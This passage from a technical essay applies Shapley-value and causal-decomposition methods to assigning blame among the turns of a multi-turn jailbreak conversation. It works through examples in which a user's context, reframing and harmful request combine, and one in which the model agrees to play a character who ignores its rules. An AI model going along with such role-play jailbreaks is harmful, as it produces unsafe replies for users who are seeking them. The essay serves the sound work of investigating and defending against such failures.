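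Together, the axioms force an equal division of every interaction among the turns involved. Additivity lets the analyst treat the interactions as separate scores and divide them one at a time. For example, the interaction between A and C is a score of 0.20 when both turns are present and 0 otherwise. B never changes this score, so it receives nothing. A and C are interchangeable, and their shares must add up to 0.20, so each gets 0.10. By the same reasoning, B and C get 0.10 each from their interaction, and all three turns get 0.10 each from the three-way interaction of 0.30. A's total is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. C gets 0.10 from each of the three interactions and 0.10 from its own separate effect, for a total of 0.40.

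So averaging removes the dependence on order by adopting a rule for sharing interactions. Whether it is the right rule depends mostly on symmetry. A decomposition in a single fixed order already satisfies the other three axioms: its credits add up, it gives nothing to a turn that never changes the score, and its credits for two scores can be added. In a conversation, symmetry is open to dispute. It splits the interaction between the context and the request down the middle, although one is innocuous by itself and the other is harmful, and although one came first. (An analyst who thinks chronology should count can average over only some of the orders.)

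The average is also a poor guide to what a turn contributes in any particular order. In this example, a turn with a credit of 0.20 contributes between 0 and 0.50, depending on the order. The request contributes between 0.10 and 0.80, but no order gives it its average credit of 0.40.

The average does, however, have a clear advantage over removing one turn at a time when turns can replace each other. In the altered conversation, the full score was only 0.30 because either piece of preparation was enough, and A and B both had leave-one-out effects of zero. The average still gives them a little credit, with Shapley values of 0.03 each, and gives the request 0.23.

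### Use in the study of inequality

*Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) introduced the Shapley value to the study of inequality, in work first circulated in 1999. It treats the factors behind a distribution as the players. In the earlier example, the decline of unions added 20 or 15 percentage points to the share of low-paid workers, depending on the order, and the growth in degrees subtracted 15 or 10. The averages are +17.5 and −12.5, which add up to the actual rise of 5. Working backwards from the second year to the first gives the same averages with their signs reversed, so the choice of starting year doesn't change the size of either one.

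If we turned these credits into percentages, unions would account for 350% of the rise and degrees for −250%. Audoly and colleagues warn that reading credits as proportions can mislead when some are negative. Negative credits could easily arise in a conversation where one turn makes an unsafe reply less likely.

The axioms fit conversation turns somewhat better than they fit wages. Shapley's theorem is about players who are either present or absent, and a turn is similarly either intact or blank. Wages depend on variables such as years of experience, which can take many values. For functions of such variables, Christiansen needs nine axioms to single out the averaged decomposition.

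### Dividing the same text differently

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the turns involved, so the result depends on how the conversation is split into turns. Suppose the user had sent the context A as two messages, A₁ and A₂, neither of which has any effect without the other. The words would be the same, as would the model's behavior when both messages are present. But the interaction of 0.20 between A and C would now involve three messages, two of them from A, so A's share would rise from a half to two thirds. A's share of the 0.30 interaction would rise from a third to a half. The total for A would become 0.133 + 0.150 = 0.283.

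| How the user sent the preparation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in one message | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| A in two messages, both necessary | 0.283 | 0.175 | 0.342 |
| A in ten messages, all necessary | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| A in two messages, either one sufficient | 0.117 | 0.225 | 0.458 |

A user who spreads a story over ten messages makes the request look less important, and one who repeats the story makes the request look more important. Merging turns also changes the credits. If A and B form a single message, that message receives 0.35 and the request 0.45. Biewen lists the same problem among the disadvantages of the Shapley decomposition in economics, where splitting one factor into several can change the credits of the others.

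*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) also shows the effect in experiments with language models that stand in for survey respondents and choose between two products. For a choice between two flights, Mohammadi divided credit for the model's answer among 49 pieces of the prompt, mostly single words. With the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the two prices and two travel times typically received 19.1% of the credit, measured in absolute value. Their share rose when Mohammadi grouped words into larger pieces, partly because a price then also received the credit of neighboring words. Even when the rest of the prompt was a single piece, it kept more than a third of the credit. Wording therefore still mattered a great deal after the regrouping, though the exact percentages changed.

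Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value offers a partial remedy. The analyst first puts the turns into groups, then averages only over orders that keep each group together. This method splits each interaction equally among the groups it involves, then splits each group's share equally among its members in that interaction. If A₁ and A₂, the two halves of the context, form one group and B and C are each in a group alone, A₁ and A₂ receive 0.10 each. Their total returns to 0.20, while B has 0.20 and C has 0.40.

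The Owen value restores the old answer because the analyst has decided that the two messages belong together. Another analyst might instead group A and B as one maneuver, which would give each of them 0.175 and the request 0.45. Some groupings are easy to defend, such as consecutive messages in which a user continues the same sentence. Others depend on a theory of how the jailbreak worked, so it is safer to choose the groups before looking at any scores. Audoly and colleagues recommend the grouped version for inputs that change together, such as all the prices in an economic model.

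### Cost and sampling

An exact calculation for ten turns requires all 1,024 subset scores. If the investigator replays each edited conversation 50 times to estimate its score, that takes 51,200 runs. A single accounting order requires scoring only eleven versions of the conversation, which takes 550 runs. Treating the ten turns as five pairs would reduce the exact calculation to 32 subsets and 1,600 runs, but the investigator would learn nothing about the individual turns within a pair.

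For longer conversations, the usual shortcut is permutation sampling. The investigator picks a random accounting order, restores the turns one by one in that order, and records how much the score changes at each step. She repeats this with many random orders and averages the changes for each turn. Mohammadi scored all 2,048 combinations for a prompt with 11 possible edits, but used 1,000 random orders for the 49 pieces of the flight question.

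Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use the same procedure to choose which sentences a model should read, and prove a bound on its error. For an outcome score between 0 and 1, the bound implies that with 95% probability every turn's estimated credit is within

√(2 ln(40n) / M)

of its true value, where n is the number of turns and M the number of random orders. (Their full bound has another term for errors in the scores themselves, because they train a small network to predict those scores.) Quadrupling the number of orders halves the bound. For ten turns it is 0.49 with 50 orders, far too wide to separate 0.20 from 0.40, and reaches 0.05 only with about 4,800. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and real errors are usually smaller.

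Sampling many orders also averages out random errors in the scores, so each score need not be precise. Sampling 500 random orders of ten turns, with one reply per version, takes 5,500 runs. If a grader marks each reply as safe or unsafe, the standard error of each turn's credit is at most about 0.045.

### Credit for utterances in a negotiation

Researchers have applied this approach to dialogue, although mostly to train models rather than to investigate failures. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to negotiate, persuade and cooperate in SOTOPIA, a set of role-playing scenarios in which two agents pursue private goals. A judge model scores each dialogue only at the end, but the researchers wanted a reward for every utterance. An earlier method, Sotopia-RL, let a language model decide how to divide the credit among utterances.

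Feng and colleagues calculate the credit from edited dialogues. They keep a subset of the agent's utterances and the partner's replies to them, drop the rest, and have two models continue the dialogue to its end. They score each subset from two continuations. For an agent with eight utterances, their formula gives a sample of 98 of the 256 possible subsets, which requires 196 continuations. The sample always includes the empty set, the full set, each utterance alone, and each set with one utterance missing, because the smallest and largest sets each carry the most weight in the Shapley formula. They then estimate the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the scores.

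In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game while Benjamin wants help with a speech. The score is 5.0 without any of her four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. The method credits 0.4 of this 3.0-point gain to her saying that she needs to win the game, 0.8 to a first offer to help, 1.5 to a more concrete offer, and 0.3 to a closing line. The concrete offer adds 2.5 on its own but 1.2 when the other three utterances are present, so its effect partly overlaps with theirs. Before training, the researchers rescale the credits to run from 0 to 10, so the closing line's reward becomes 0 despite its positive contribution, and the credits no longer add up to the 3.0-point gain.

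On 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. A version that rewarded each utterance by its score when present alone reached 6.89, so averaging over combinations seems to have helped. When five human experts compared the credits for fairness, they preferred the new method's in 67.1% of comparisons and the old method's in 15.7%. But 14 scenarios is a small sample, and these results mainly show that the credits make useful rewards and look reasonable to people, which is weaker than showing that they measure each utterance's influence correctly.

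### Pieces of context that look weak alone

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested combinations of context directly. When an AI agent chooses its next action, its context may include the user's request, lookup results, old memories and notes from untrusted sources. The researchers built 450 tasks with eight such pieces of context each and scored all 256 subsets of those pieces, using four models. The score measured how strongly the model favored the correct tool or the correct value to give it. They then measured how much of this influence involved unauthorized competitors, meaning pieces that the agent had no permission to rely on and that pointed to a different answer.

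Unauthorized competitors were involved in 14.9% of the influence when only the effects of single pieces were counted, and in 34.5% when pairs and trios were included. Liao and colleagues conclude that testing one piece at a time misses much of the unauthorized influence, because an outdated record may do little alone but interact strongly with a valid one.

Most of that increase arises because a trio has three chances to include an unauthorized piece, while a single piece has only one. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the figure for singles, pairs and trios together was 28.4%, so the excess over chance is about 6 percentage points. For the two Qwen models, they also report this excess by combination size. Averaged over both models and three datasets, it grows from 3.8 points for single pieces to 6.7 when pairs and trios are included. Combinations therefore add some information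 that single pieces miss, but much less than the doubling of the raw figure suggests.

The excess also nearly vanishes when the researchers measure interactions by deleting pieces from the complete prompt. The hidden influence appears mainly when other evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorized two bags on a flight, but an old preference was for four. The model Qwen3-4B answered two when it had the complete prompt. It answered four when the authorization was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed too. The Shapley value includes cases where the authorization is missing, whether or not the investigator cares about them.

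Selecting pieces of context by their individual effects can miss ones that matter in combination. Liao and colleagues tried selecting eight of 16 pieces for a full analysis. Selecting by each piece's effect alone kept 78.6% of the unauthorized competitors, while taking pairs into account kept 87.8%. An investigator facing a thirty-turn conversation might similarly discard turns that do nothing by themselves. In the three-turn example, she would discard both the context and the reframing.

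### Whether one number is enough

Biewen objects that averaging hides interactions, and prefers to report them separately. For example, if union membership falls partly because jobs move to industries with few unions, some of the effect on wages comes from both changes together, but the averages don't show this.

Averaging over every order can hide how turns interact. Suppose the three-turn conversation is compared with a second one in which the turns don't interact: A always adds 0.20 to the probability of an unsafe reply, B adds 0.20 and C adds 0.40. Both conversations have the same Shapley values, but blanking the request leaves a 40% chance of an unsafe reply in the second and no chance in the original. Someone deciding which message a filter should block would want to know about this difference, which the Shapley values don't show.

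An average can also combine positive and negative effects. Mohammadi inserted the word "only" before the cheaper flight's price in 1,024 versions of the question, which differed slightly in wording and layout. The word made Meta's Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248. In the original wording, it raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531. The word's Shapley value is a weighted average of these 1,024 effects, so it could be close to zero even though the word often changes the probability.

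Biewen does not call the Shapley decomposition wrong, and a single additive figure is sometimes unavoidable. Christiansen gives the example of money divided among several parties, where the shares must add up to the amount available. A training algorithm like the one Feng and colleagues use also needs one number for each utterance and cannot use a list of interactions, although its rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. An investigation of a jailbreak rarely faces either constraint. The leave-one-out effect, unlike the Shapley value, directly answers whether the model would have refused without a certain message.

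An investigator can report several numbers. The Shapley values can be calculated from Biewen's separate effects and interactions, but those effects and interactions can't be recovered from the Shapley values. For longer prompts, where a full list of interactions would be unreadable, Mohammadi reports three figures for each piece: its effect when added alone, its effect when removed from the complete prompt, and its Shapley value. These are 0, 0.50 and 0.20 for the context A, and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.40 for the request. In the conversation without interactions, all three figures for A would be 0.20.

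## Counting turns only in the order they occurred

The Shapley value gives equal weight to orders that begin with the harmful request and orders that end with it. But the user in the three-turn example sent the context (A) first, then the reframing (B), then the request (C). An investigator could reasonably object that a conversation, unlike the causes of a wage gap, has a true order, and that she should count the turns only in that order. This would remove path dependence, since one order gives one set of credits.

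### When only one order is admissible

If chronological order is the only admissible order, each turn's credit is its prefix difference, the score up to and including the turn minus the score just before it. *SPRM* proves this for the steps a language model takes in solving a math problem. It averages each step's marginal contributions over only the admissible orders, meaning those that respect time and causation. The proof is short because it assumes that only one order is admissible, which leaves each step with a single marginal contribution, its prefix difference.

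The researchers then decline to use prefix differences, which they call "operationally unattractive". The method needs an accurate estimate of the score for every prefix, and each turn's credit includes the errors of two estimates. Suppose a turn really raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80. If the first estimate is 0.06 too high and the second is 0.06 too low, the turn appears to lower the score by 0.02.

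Their replacement, Step Value Integration, represents the question and each step as a vector (a list of numbers) and trains a small network to predict from all the vectors whether the final answer is correct. It then starts every position at an empty baseline vector and moves all the vectors together, in a straight line, to their real values. Each step's credit is the part of the change in the prediction that comes from the movement of its own vector. This resembles the economists' method of splitting a long period into short ones, and it is possible because vectors, unlike messages, can take intermediate values. These intermediate vectors don't correspond to actual text, so the credits describe the small network's predictions, not how the original model would respond to an edited solution.

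The method also assumes a fixed network, a fixed baseline, a prediction smooth enough to integrate, and a straight path. The choice of path can reintroduce order dependence, because moving the first vector all the way, then the second, and so on would produce a sequential decomposition again. If we instead restore the three turns of the example gradually and at the same rate, with each interaction growing as the product of its members' progress, the credits are the Shapley values, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. The method avoids prefix differences largely by no longer counting turns in chronological order.

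In a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, a model trained on prefix differences scored 35.5 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. Training on the new credits raised the score to 50.2, but only to 36.1 when the question received no share of the credit. This is evidence that the new credits are easier to learn from, but not that they divide responsibility correctly.

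### Two ways to score an unfinished conversation

An investigator who accepts only the chronological order still has to decide how to score an unfinished conversation. She could use subset scores, keeping the turns so far and blanking the rest. The credits for A, B and C are then 0, 0 and 0.80.

Alternatively, she could forecast how the conversation will end if it continues normally. Suppose the forecast probability of an unsafe final reply is 0.08 at the start, 0.40 after A, 0.70 after B and 0.80 after C. Then A, B and C get credits of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.10. Both calculations follow the chronological order, and in each one the credits add up to the total change (0.80 in the first and 0.72 in the second). But the request gets all the credit in the first calculation and the least in the second.

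The difference comes from how each method handles later turns. When they are left blank, the context has nothing to affect, whereas forecasting them gives the context credit for the requests that tend to follow it.

These forecasts are consistent with the subset scores if users behave as follows. One user in five opens with A, and the others never ask for anything harmful. Half of those who send A then send B. After A and B, seven users in eight make the request, and after A without B, one in three does. The forecast after A and B is therefore 7/8 × 0.80 = 0.70. The forecast after A without B is 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.10. The forecast after A alone, before the user's next turn, is the average of these two, 0.40, and the forecast at the start is a fifth of that, 0.08.

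If only one user in eight instead makes the request after A and B, the forecasts become 0.02, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, so the credits are 0.08, 0 and 0.70. The request's credit rises from 0.10 to 0.70, even though the model would respond to every possible text exactly as before. Forecast credit depends on what users usually do as well as on the model, so two companies running the same model could attribute the behavior to different turns of the same transcript.

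### Forecast changes measure news

A good forecast already accounts for everything predictable, so its changes average zero over conversations drawn from the same process. In the original group of users, someone who has sent A and B makes the request seven times in eight, which raises the forecast by 0.10. Otherwise, the forecast falls by 0.70. The average change is 7/8 × 0.10 − 1/8 × 0.70 = 0.

A fully predictable turn therefore receives no credit. If every user who sent A and B went on to make the request, the forecast would already be 0.80 before the request arrived. The request would then receive no credit, even though blanking it would eliminate the unsafe replies. The same applies to the model's own messages. A concession that the model always makes at a certain point receives no credit, however much the rest of the conversation depends on it.

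Changes in the forecast therefore measure how much each turn reveals about the outcome. They are useful to a monitor that must decide during a conversation whether to stop it. They are less useful for assigning blame afterward, because a harmful action can be entirely predictable and so leave the forecast unchanged.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses forecast changes to divide the result of a series of decisions between the agent's actions (skill) and everything else (luck). In its example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Choosing the winning numbers didn't improve her expected result, so the whole gain counts as luck. In a conversation, changes at the model's messages would count as skill and changes at the user's messages as luck. If the forecast probability of an unsafe reply is 0.80 and the final reply is unsafe, the remaining 0.20 would be attributed to the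 model's sampling of that reply. Pan and Schölkopf interpret the agent's part causally, as the effect of an action compared with the agent's usual behavior, so a habitual action gets no credit.

*Martingale Score* gives a reason for caution about asking a language model to produce the forecasts. If a forecaster uses all the available information, the current forecast should not predict the direction of the next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested this on future events, debatable opinions and reviews of academic papers. They found widespread violations, in which models tended to move further toward their initial beliefs. A judge model with the same tendency would give later turns credit for confirming its first impression. The tests did not involve forecasting how conversations end, so an investigator would need to check her own forecasts against the outcomes of many conversations.

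Erratic forecasts are another danger. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a test for them based on the fact that a rational forecaster's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as uncertainty falls. The usual measures are the squared change in the forecast p and the fall in p(1 − p). If beliefs move more than uncertainty falls, on average, some turns are getting credit for noise.

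Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, uses such changes to train agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Li compares how likely the model is to take an action with and without helpful hints, and treats the log of the ratio of the two probabilities as evidence about whether the attempt will succeed. Each turn's evidence updates a running estimate, and the turn's credit depends on how far the estimate moves. Li cautions that the estimate is a relative level of support, not a calibrated probability.

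This scheme depends on order even when two turns supply equal evidence. If each adds 2 to the log-odds and the estimate starts at 0.50, the first turn raises it to 0.88 and the second to 0.98. The first turn gets 0.38 credit and the second gets 0.10, and swapping the turns would swap the credits. With the larger of two models, the method succeeded on 89.1% of tasks, compared with 81.2% when every turn received the same credit. An earlier method that scored each turn separately reached 88.4%, so the running estimate added little with that model. With the smaller model, the method succeeded on 84.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for the earlier method.

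### Fixing the order of only some turns

The analyst can also impose part of the chronological order. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern extended the Shapley value to games in which some players can enter only after others. The analyst lists the required pairs, such as "A before B", and averages over every order that satisfies them. This gives the ordinary Shapley value if there are no requirements and prefix differences if there is one for every pair.

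If the only requirement is that A comes before B, three orders remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. In these orders, the context (A) gets credits of 0, 0 and 0.20, the reframing (B) gets 0, 0.50 and 0.50, and the request (C) gets 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. The averages are about 0.07 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.40 for C. With this requirement, A loses two thirds of its original credit of 0.20, and B gains that amount.

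Credit for an interaction goes to whichever of its turns enters last. A can no longer enter after B, so it receives none of the three-way interaction of 0.30. This may be the opposite of what the analyst wanted. She might have put A first because it laid the groundwork for B, and expected this to increase A's credit.

The earlier turn gains when the two can replace each other. In the altered version of the conversation, where either piece of preparation is enough and the full score is only 0.30, the same requirement moves credit from B to A:

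| Conversation | Orders counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B reinforce each other | All six | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A and B reinforce each other | A before B | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| A or B is enough | All six | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| A or B is enough | A before B | 0.07 | 0 | 0.23 |

A requirement can also affect turns that seem unrelated to it. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) describes how players who contribute nothing can change everyone else's credit. Suppose an effect requires both X and Y, and the analyst sets no order between them. Each gets half the credit. Now add eight irrelevant messages and require them to follow X in a fixed sequence. Y can enter at any of ten positions, and only one of them is before X, so X enters last only one time in ten and X's share falls from a half to a tenth. A later variant avoids this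 by dividing each joint effect according to the requirements among only the turns involved in it. Investigators who use partial orders on long transcripts, which often include small talk, should probably prefer that variant.

### When earlier causes get the credit

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced restricted orders to the explanation of machine learning models. They keep the other Shapley axioms but drop symmetry, so the analyst can weight the orders freely. Counting only orders in which causes precede their effects is meant to favor root causes, and reversing those orders is meant to favor immediate causes. Their argument concerns redundant information, as when one variable completely determines another. Both are then equally informative about the prediction, and an analyst may want to give all the credit to the one that came first.

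When a variable is missing, the researchers average over the values it is likely to have, given the variables that are present. In a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. But it received the most credit of any variable when the researchers put age, sex, race and native country before everything else, because sex helps predict later variables such as occupation and working hours. An early conversation turn would not get this kind of credit for predicting later turns if missing turns were replaced with blanks.

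Frye and colleagues also applied strict time order to recordings of brain activity, which a model classified as showing a seizure or not. Each recording lasted one second and had 178 time steps. The credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, so no part of it was systematically more informative than another. The early steps got the credit because they came first and the later ones mostly repeated them. The researchers see this as a more concise explanation, which is fair if the goal is to find out how soon the model could have made its prediction, but it would be misleading as an account of which moments mattered. Chronological credit could similarly go almost entirely to the first few messages of a conversation in which a user applies the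 same pressure in every message.

In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) find that the method favors root causes when the variables mostly carry redundant information. When the variables explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, the later one gets more credit. For example, if the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)² and the two variables are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, they contribute equally, but whichever comes second gets three times as much credit for explaining the variance.

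Even strongly correlated variables can explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. In data on violent crime in American communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58% of the variance alone, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22%. Together they explained 22.70%, although their correlation was 0.79. Whichever variable the analyst puts second therefore gets credit for well over its individual figure, so an analyst who puts a variable first because it is the root cause reduces its credit.

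Kelen and colleagues recommend models that add up a separate function of each variable. They prove that the later variable then never gets more credit than it would get alone, provided the functions don't tend to move in opposite directions. But with the two crime variables, such a model explained only 10.83% of the variance, less than half the original figure. For a jailbreak that depends on combining messages, such a model would leave out much of what the investigator is trying to explain.

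They also suggest explaining log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. This helps somewhat in the three-turn example. Once the request is present, adding A and B raises the probability by 0.70, of which 0.30 (43%) is their joint effect beyond their separate effects. On the log-odds scale, the rise is 3.58 and the joint effect is 0.88 (25%). The later piece of preparation would still gain, but by less. The scores of 0 without the request would also need adjustment, because their log-odds are infinite.

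### Varying the priorities

A partial order usually permits many full orders, and the analyst may not want to count them equally. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed ordering requirements with an adjustable weight for each player. The method builds an order from the end backward. At each stage, the last open place can go to any unplaced player that doesn't have to come before another unplaced player. Players with larger weights are more likely to be chosen, so they tend to come later in the order. A correction for the number of candidates at each stage ensures that equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely.

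Lee and colleagues recommend varying one weight while keeping the others fixed, which they call priority sweeping. For the three-turn conversation, with A required to precede B and both given a weight of 1, a sweep over the request's weight gives:

| Weight of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
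| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Even when A must come before B, the request's credit ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, the same as across all six orders. The sweep is useful because it shows this instability, which a single average would hide.

The choice of requirements can matter as much as the weights. Lee and colleagues used the same income data as Frye and colleagues to compare a rough grouping of the variables with a more detailed set of causal relations, and the credits changed noticeably. Adding or removing one requirement usually shifted the credits by less than 5%, but a few requirements had much larger effects. Lee and colleagues advise checking those most carefully, since the analyst assumes the requirements rather than observing them.

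In a conversation, the analyst does observe which turn came first. What she doesn't observe is whether a later turn needed the earlier one. Some messages make no sense without an earlier message, such as a request to continue "the story above". Others, like the request in the example, could have opened the conversation. Full chronological accounting treats both kinds alike, as if every turn could enter only after all the turns before it. (It also leaves open how much credit an earlier turn should get for causing a later one.)

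Suppose a second user sends the same three messages in the order C, A, B, and the model's final reply depends only on which messages are present. The reply is again unsafe 80% of the time. Chronological accounting with subset scores credits the second user's request with 0.10, whereas the first user's identical request received 0.80. The transcripts show which order each user chose, but not that the first request was eight times as responsible. That figure comes from the analyst's rule of giving each joint effect to the turn that completes it.

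## When an earlier turn causes a later one

To keep the arithmetic simple, the three-turn example used the same model replies between the user's messages in every version. In a real conversation, a user's message shapes the model's reply, which becomes context for everything after it, and the user reads that reply before deciding what to send next. Without an early turn, some later turns might never have occurred. The analyst therefore has to decide how much credit the early turn gets for the turns it brought about, and choosing an accounting order doesn't fully settle this.

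### Replies and users as causes

Researchers can measure how an earlier reply influences a later one by writing the earlier reply themselves. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, then measured how this changed the odds of a "Yes" to the second. The two versions of the conversation differed by a single token, so the inserted answer caused the whole difference in the odds. Some inserted answers made the same answer to the second question more likely, and others made the opposite answer more likely. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) reversed how the attention heads used the earlier answer.

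Longer replies have less uniform effects. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* replaced one of the model's replies at a time with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model rewrite its later replies. The test used 237 conversations, selected because the model had done worse in them than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. Rerunning a failed conversation can improve the result by chance, but a control experiment with one of the models found gains beyond chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often respond about as well without their own earlier replies in the context, and that removing those replies partly restored performance on math problems spread over several turns.

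Recorded conversations are hard to compare because users also shape them. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot. Given the rude chatbot, a therapist calms the conversation down, while an internet troll escalates it. The rudeness of the resulting conversations depends partly on the people in them, so comparing rude conversations with polite ones would mix the effect of rudeness with the effect of personality. Similarly, conversations with an early compliant reply might end badly more often because persistent users are better at getting such a reply and also more likely to keep pushing afterward.

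Fresh and Shin call conversations path-dependent, meaning that each message changes the conditions for later ones. This is closer to how economic historians use the term. Fresh and Shin distinguish three effects: that of changing one message while keeping the history before it fixed, that of changing the policy that generates the chatbot's messages, and that of having one whole conversation instead of another. A turn's credit can likewise mean several things, depending on what else the analyst allows to change.

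### Holding the later turn fixed or letting it respond

*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which two causes occur in sequence and the earlier one can affect whether the later one happens. Its running example is two advertisements, where seeing the first may lead someone to see the second.

In a conversation, the earlier cause could be a user's message asking the model to play a character who ignores its usual rules, and the later cause could be a reply in which the model agrees. The user then makes a harmful request, which stays in place in every version. The outcome score is the probability that the final reply is unsafe:

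| | Model doesn't agree | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Message blank | 0 | 0.30 |
| Message intact | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Suppose the model agrees if it receives the message and never agrees otherwise. The real conversation is then the one with a score of 0.80. Without the message, the score would have been 0.

An analyst who removes the message first has to decide whether to hold the reply fixed. If she does, the conversation contains a blank message followed by the model's agreement, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.30, so the message gets 0.50. Removing the reply then lowers the score from 0.30 to 0, so the reply gets 0.30.

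If she lets the reply change when she removes the message, the reply disappears too. The score falls from 0.80 to 0 in one step, so the message gets 0.80 and the reply gets nothing.

If she removes the reply first, this choice makes no difference, because changing a reply can't alter the message before it. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.10, so she attributes 0.70 to the reply and the remaining 0.10 to the message.

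| Treatment of the reply | Removed first | Credit to message | Credit to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Message | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fixed | Reply | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fixed | Average of both orders | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Free to respond | Message | 0.80 | 0 |
| Free to respond | Reply | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Free to respond | Average of both orders | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Both averages are Shapley values, but they rank the causes differently. The reply matters more if the analyst holds it fixed, and the message matters more if she lets the reply change with it. Averaging over every order removes the need to choose an order, but the analyst must still choose how to treat the reply. A report that gives "the Shapley values" of a conversation should therefore also state whether later turns were held fixed or allowed to change.

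Letting the reply change with the user's message shows what would have happened if the user had never sent it. Holding the reply fixed shows how much the message still matters once the model has agreed, though the edited transcript is odd, since the model agrees to something nobody asked for. Both are reasonable things to measure, but the choice affects who gets the blame. Using the same four scores correctly, a developer could report that the user's message accounts for all of the risk and the model's reply for none, while a critic could report that the reply accounts for seven eighths, since declining would have cut the risk from 0.80 to 0.10.

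In longer conversations, the analyst can choose separately for each later turn whether to hold it fixed or let it change in response to earlier turns. The replacement experiment in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* let the model's later replies change but held the user's later messages fixed, so its results leave out any effect a reply has by changing what the user says next.

### The five parts of the combined effect

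Weitze calls the amount to explain the combined effect. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with neither cause, which is 0.80 here. He shows that it always splits into five parts:

- The direct effect of the message is what it does when the model doesn't agree: 0.10 − 0 = 0.10.
- The direct effect of the reply is what it does without the message, which counts only if the model would have agreed anyway. Here it would not have, so this part is 0.
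- The indirect effect is the reply's separate effect of 0.30, to the extent that the message brought the reply about. Here it did so entirely, so this part is 0.30.
- The direct interaction is the extra effect of having both, 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.30 + 0 = 0.40, to the extent that the reply would have occurred anyway. This part is 0.
- The indirect interaction is the same extra effect of 0.40, to the extent that the message brought the reply about. This part is 0.40.

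A less extreme case illustrates all five. Suppose the model agrees 60% of the time when it receives the message and 20% of the time when the message is blank. The table compares this case with the original example and with a model that agrees whether or not it receives the message.

| Part | Agrees only with the message | Agrees either way | Agrees 60% with, 20% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of message | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
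| Direct effect of reply | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Indirect effect | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Direct interaction | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Indirect interaction | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Combined effect | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The two direct effects each belong to a single cause. The other three parts need both, and Weitze argues that each cause has a reasonable claim to them. In the case of the indirect effect, someone could credit the message for starting the chain of events or the reply for producing the result. He therefore defines a causal decomposition as one that gives each cause its own direct effect and divides the three joint parts in any proportions:

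credit to message = direct effect of message + λ₁ × indirect effect + λ₂ × direct interaction + λ₃ × indirect interaction,

where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are each between 0 and 1. The reply gets its own direct effect and the rest of each joint part.

All the decompositions in the earlier table fit this formula. Removing the reply first sets every λ to 0. Removing the message first sets every λ to 1 if the reply can change as a result, but sets λ₁ to 0 if the analyst holds the reply fixed. So the order determines which cause gets the interactions, and when the message is removed first, whether the reply can change determines which cause gets the indirect effect.

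### Four properties and a theorem

Weitze also reaches this definition from another direction, by listing four properties that a causal decomposition should have:

- **Linearity.** Credits for two outcomes can be added, as in Shapley's additivity axiom, and doubling the outcome doubles the credits.
- **No credit for no effect.** A cause gets nothing if it can't occur or if it makes no difference to the outcome in any circumstances.
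- **No blame for no harm.** A cause can't get negative credit if it never lowers the outcome, directly or through the other cause, and helps at least as much when the other is present.
- **Symmetry of causal changes.** Bringing about the later cause earns the earlier one as much as preventing it would cost.

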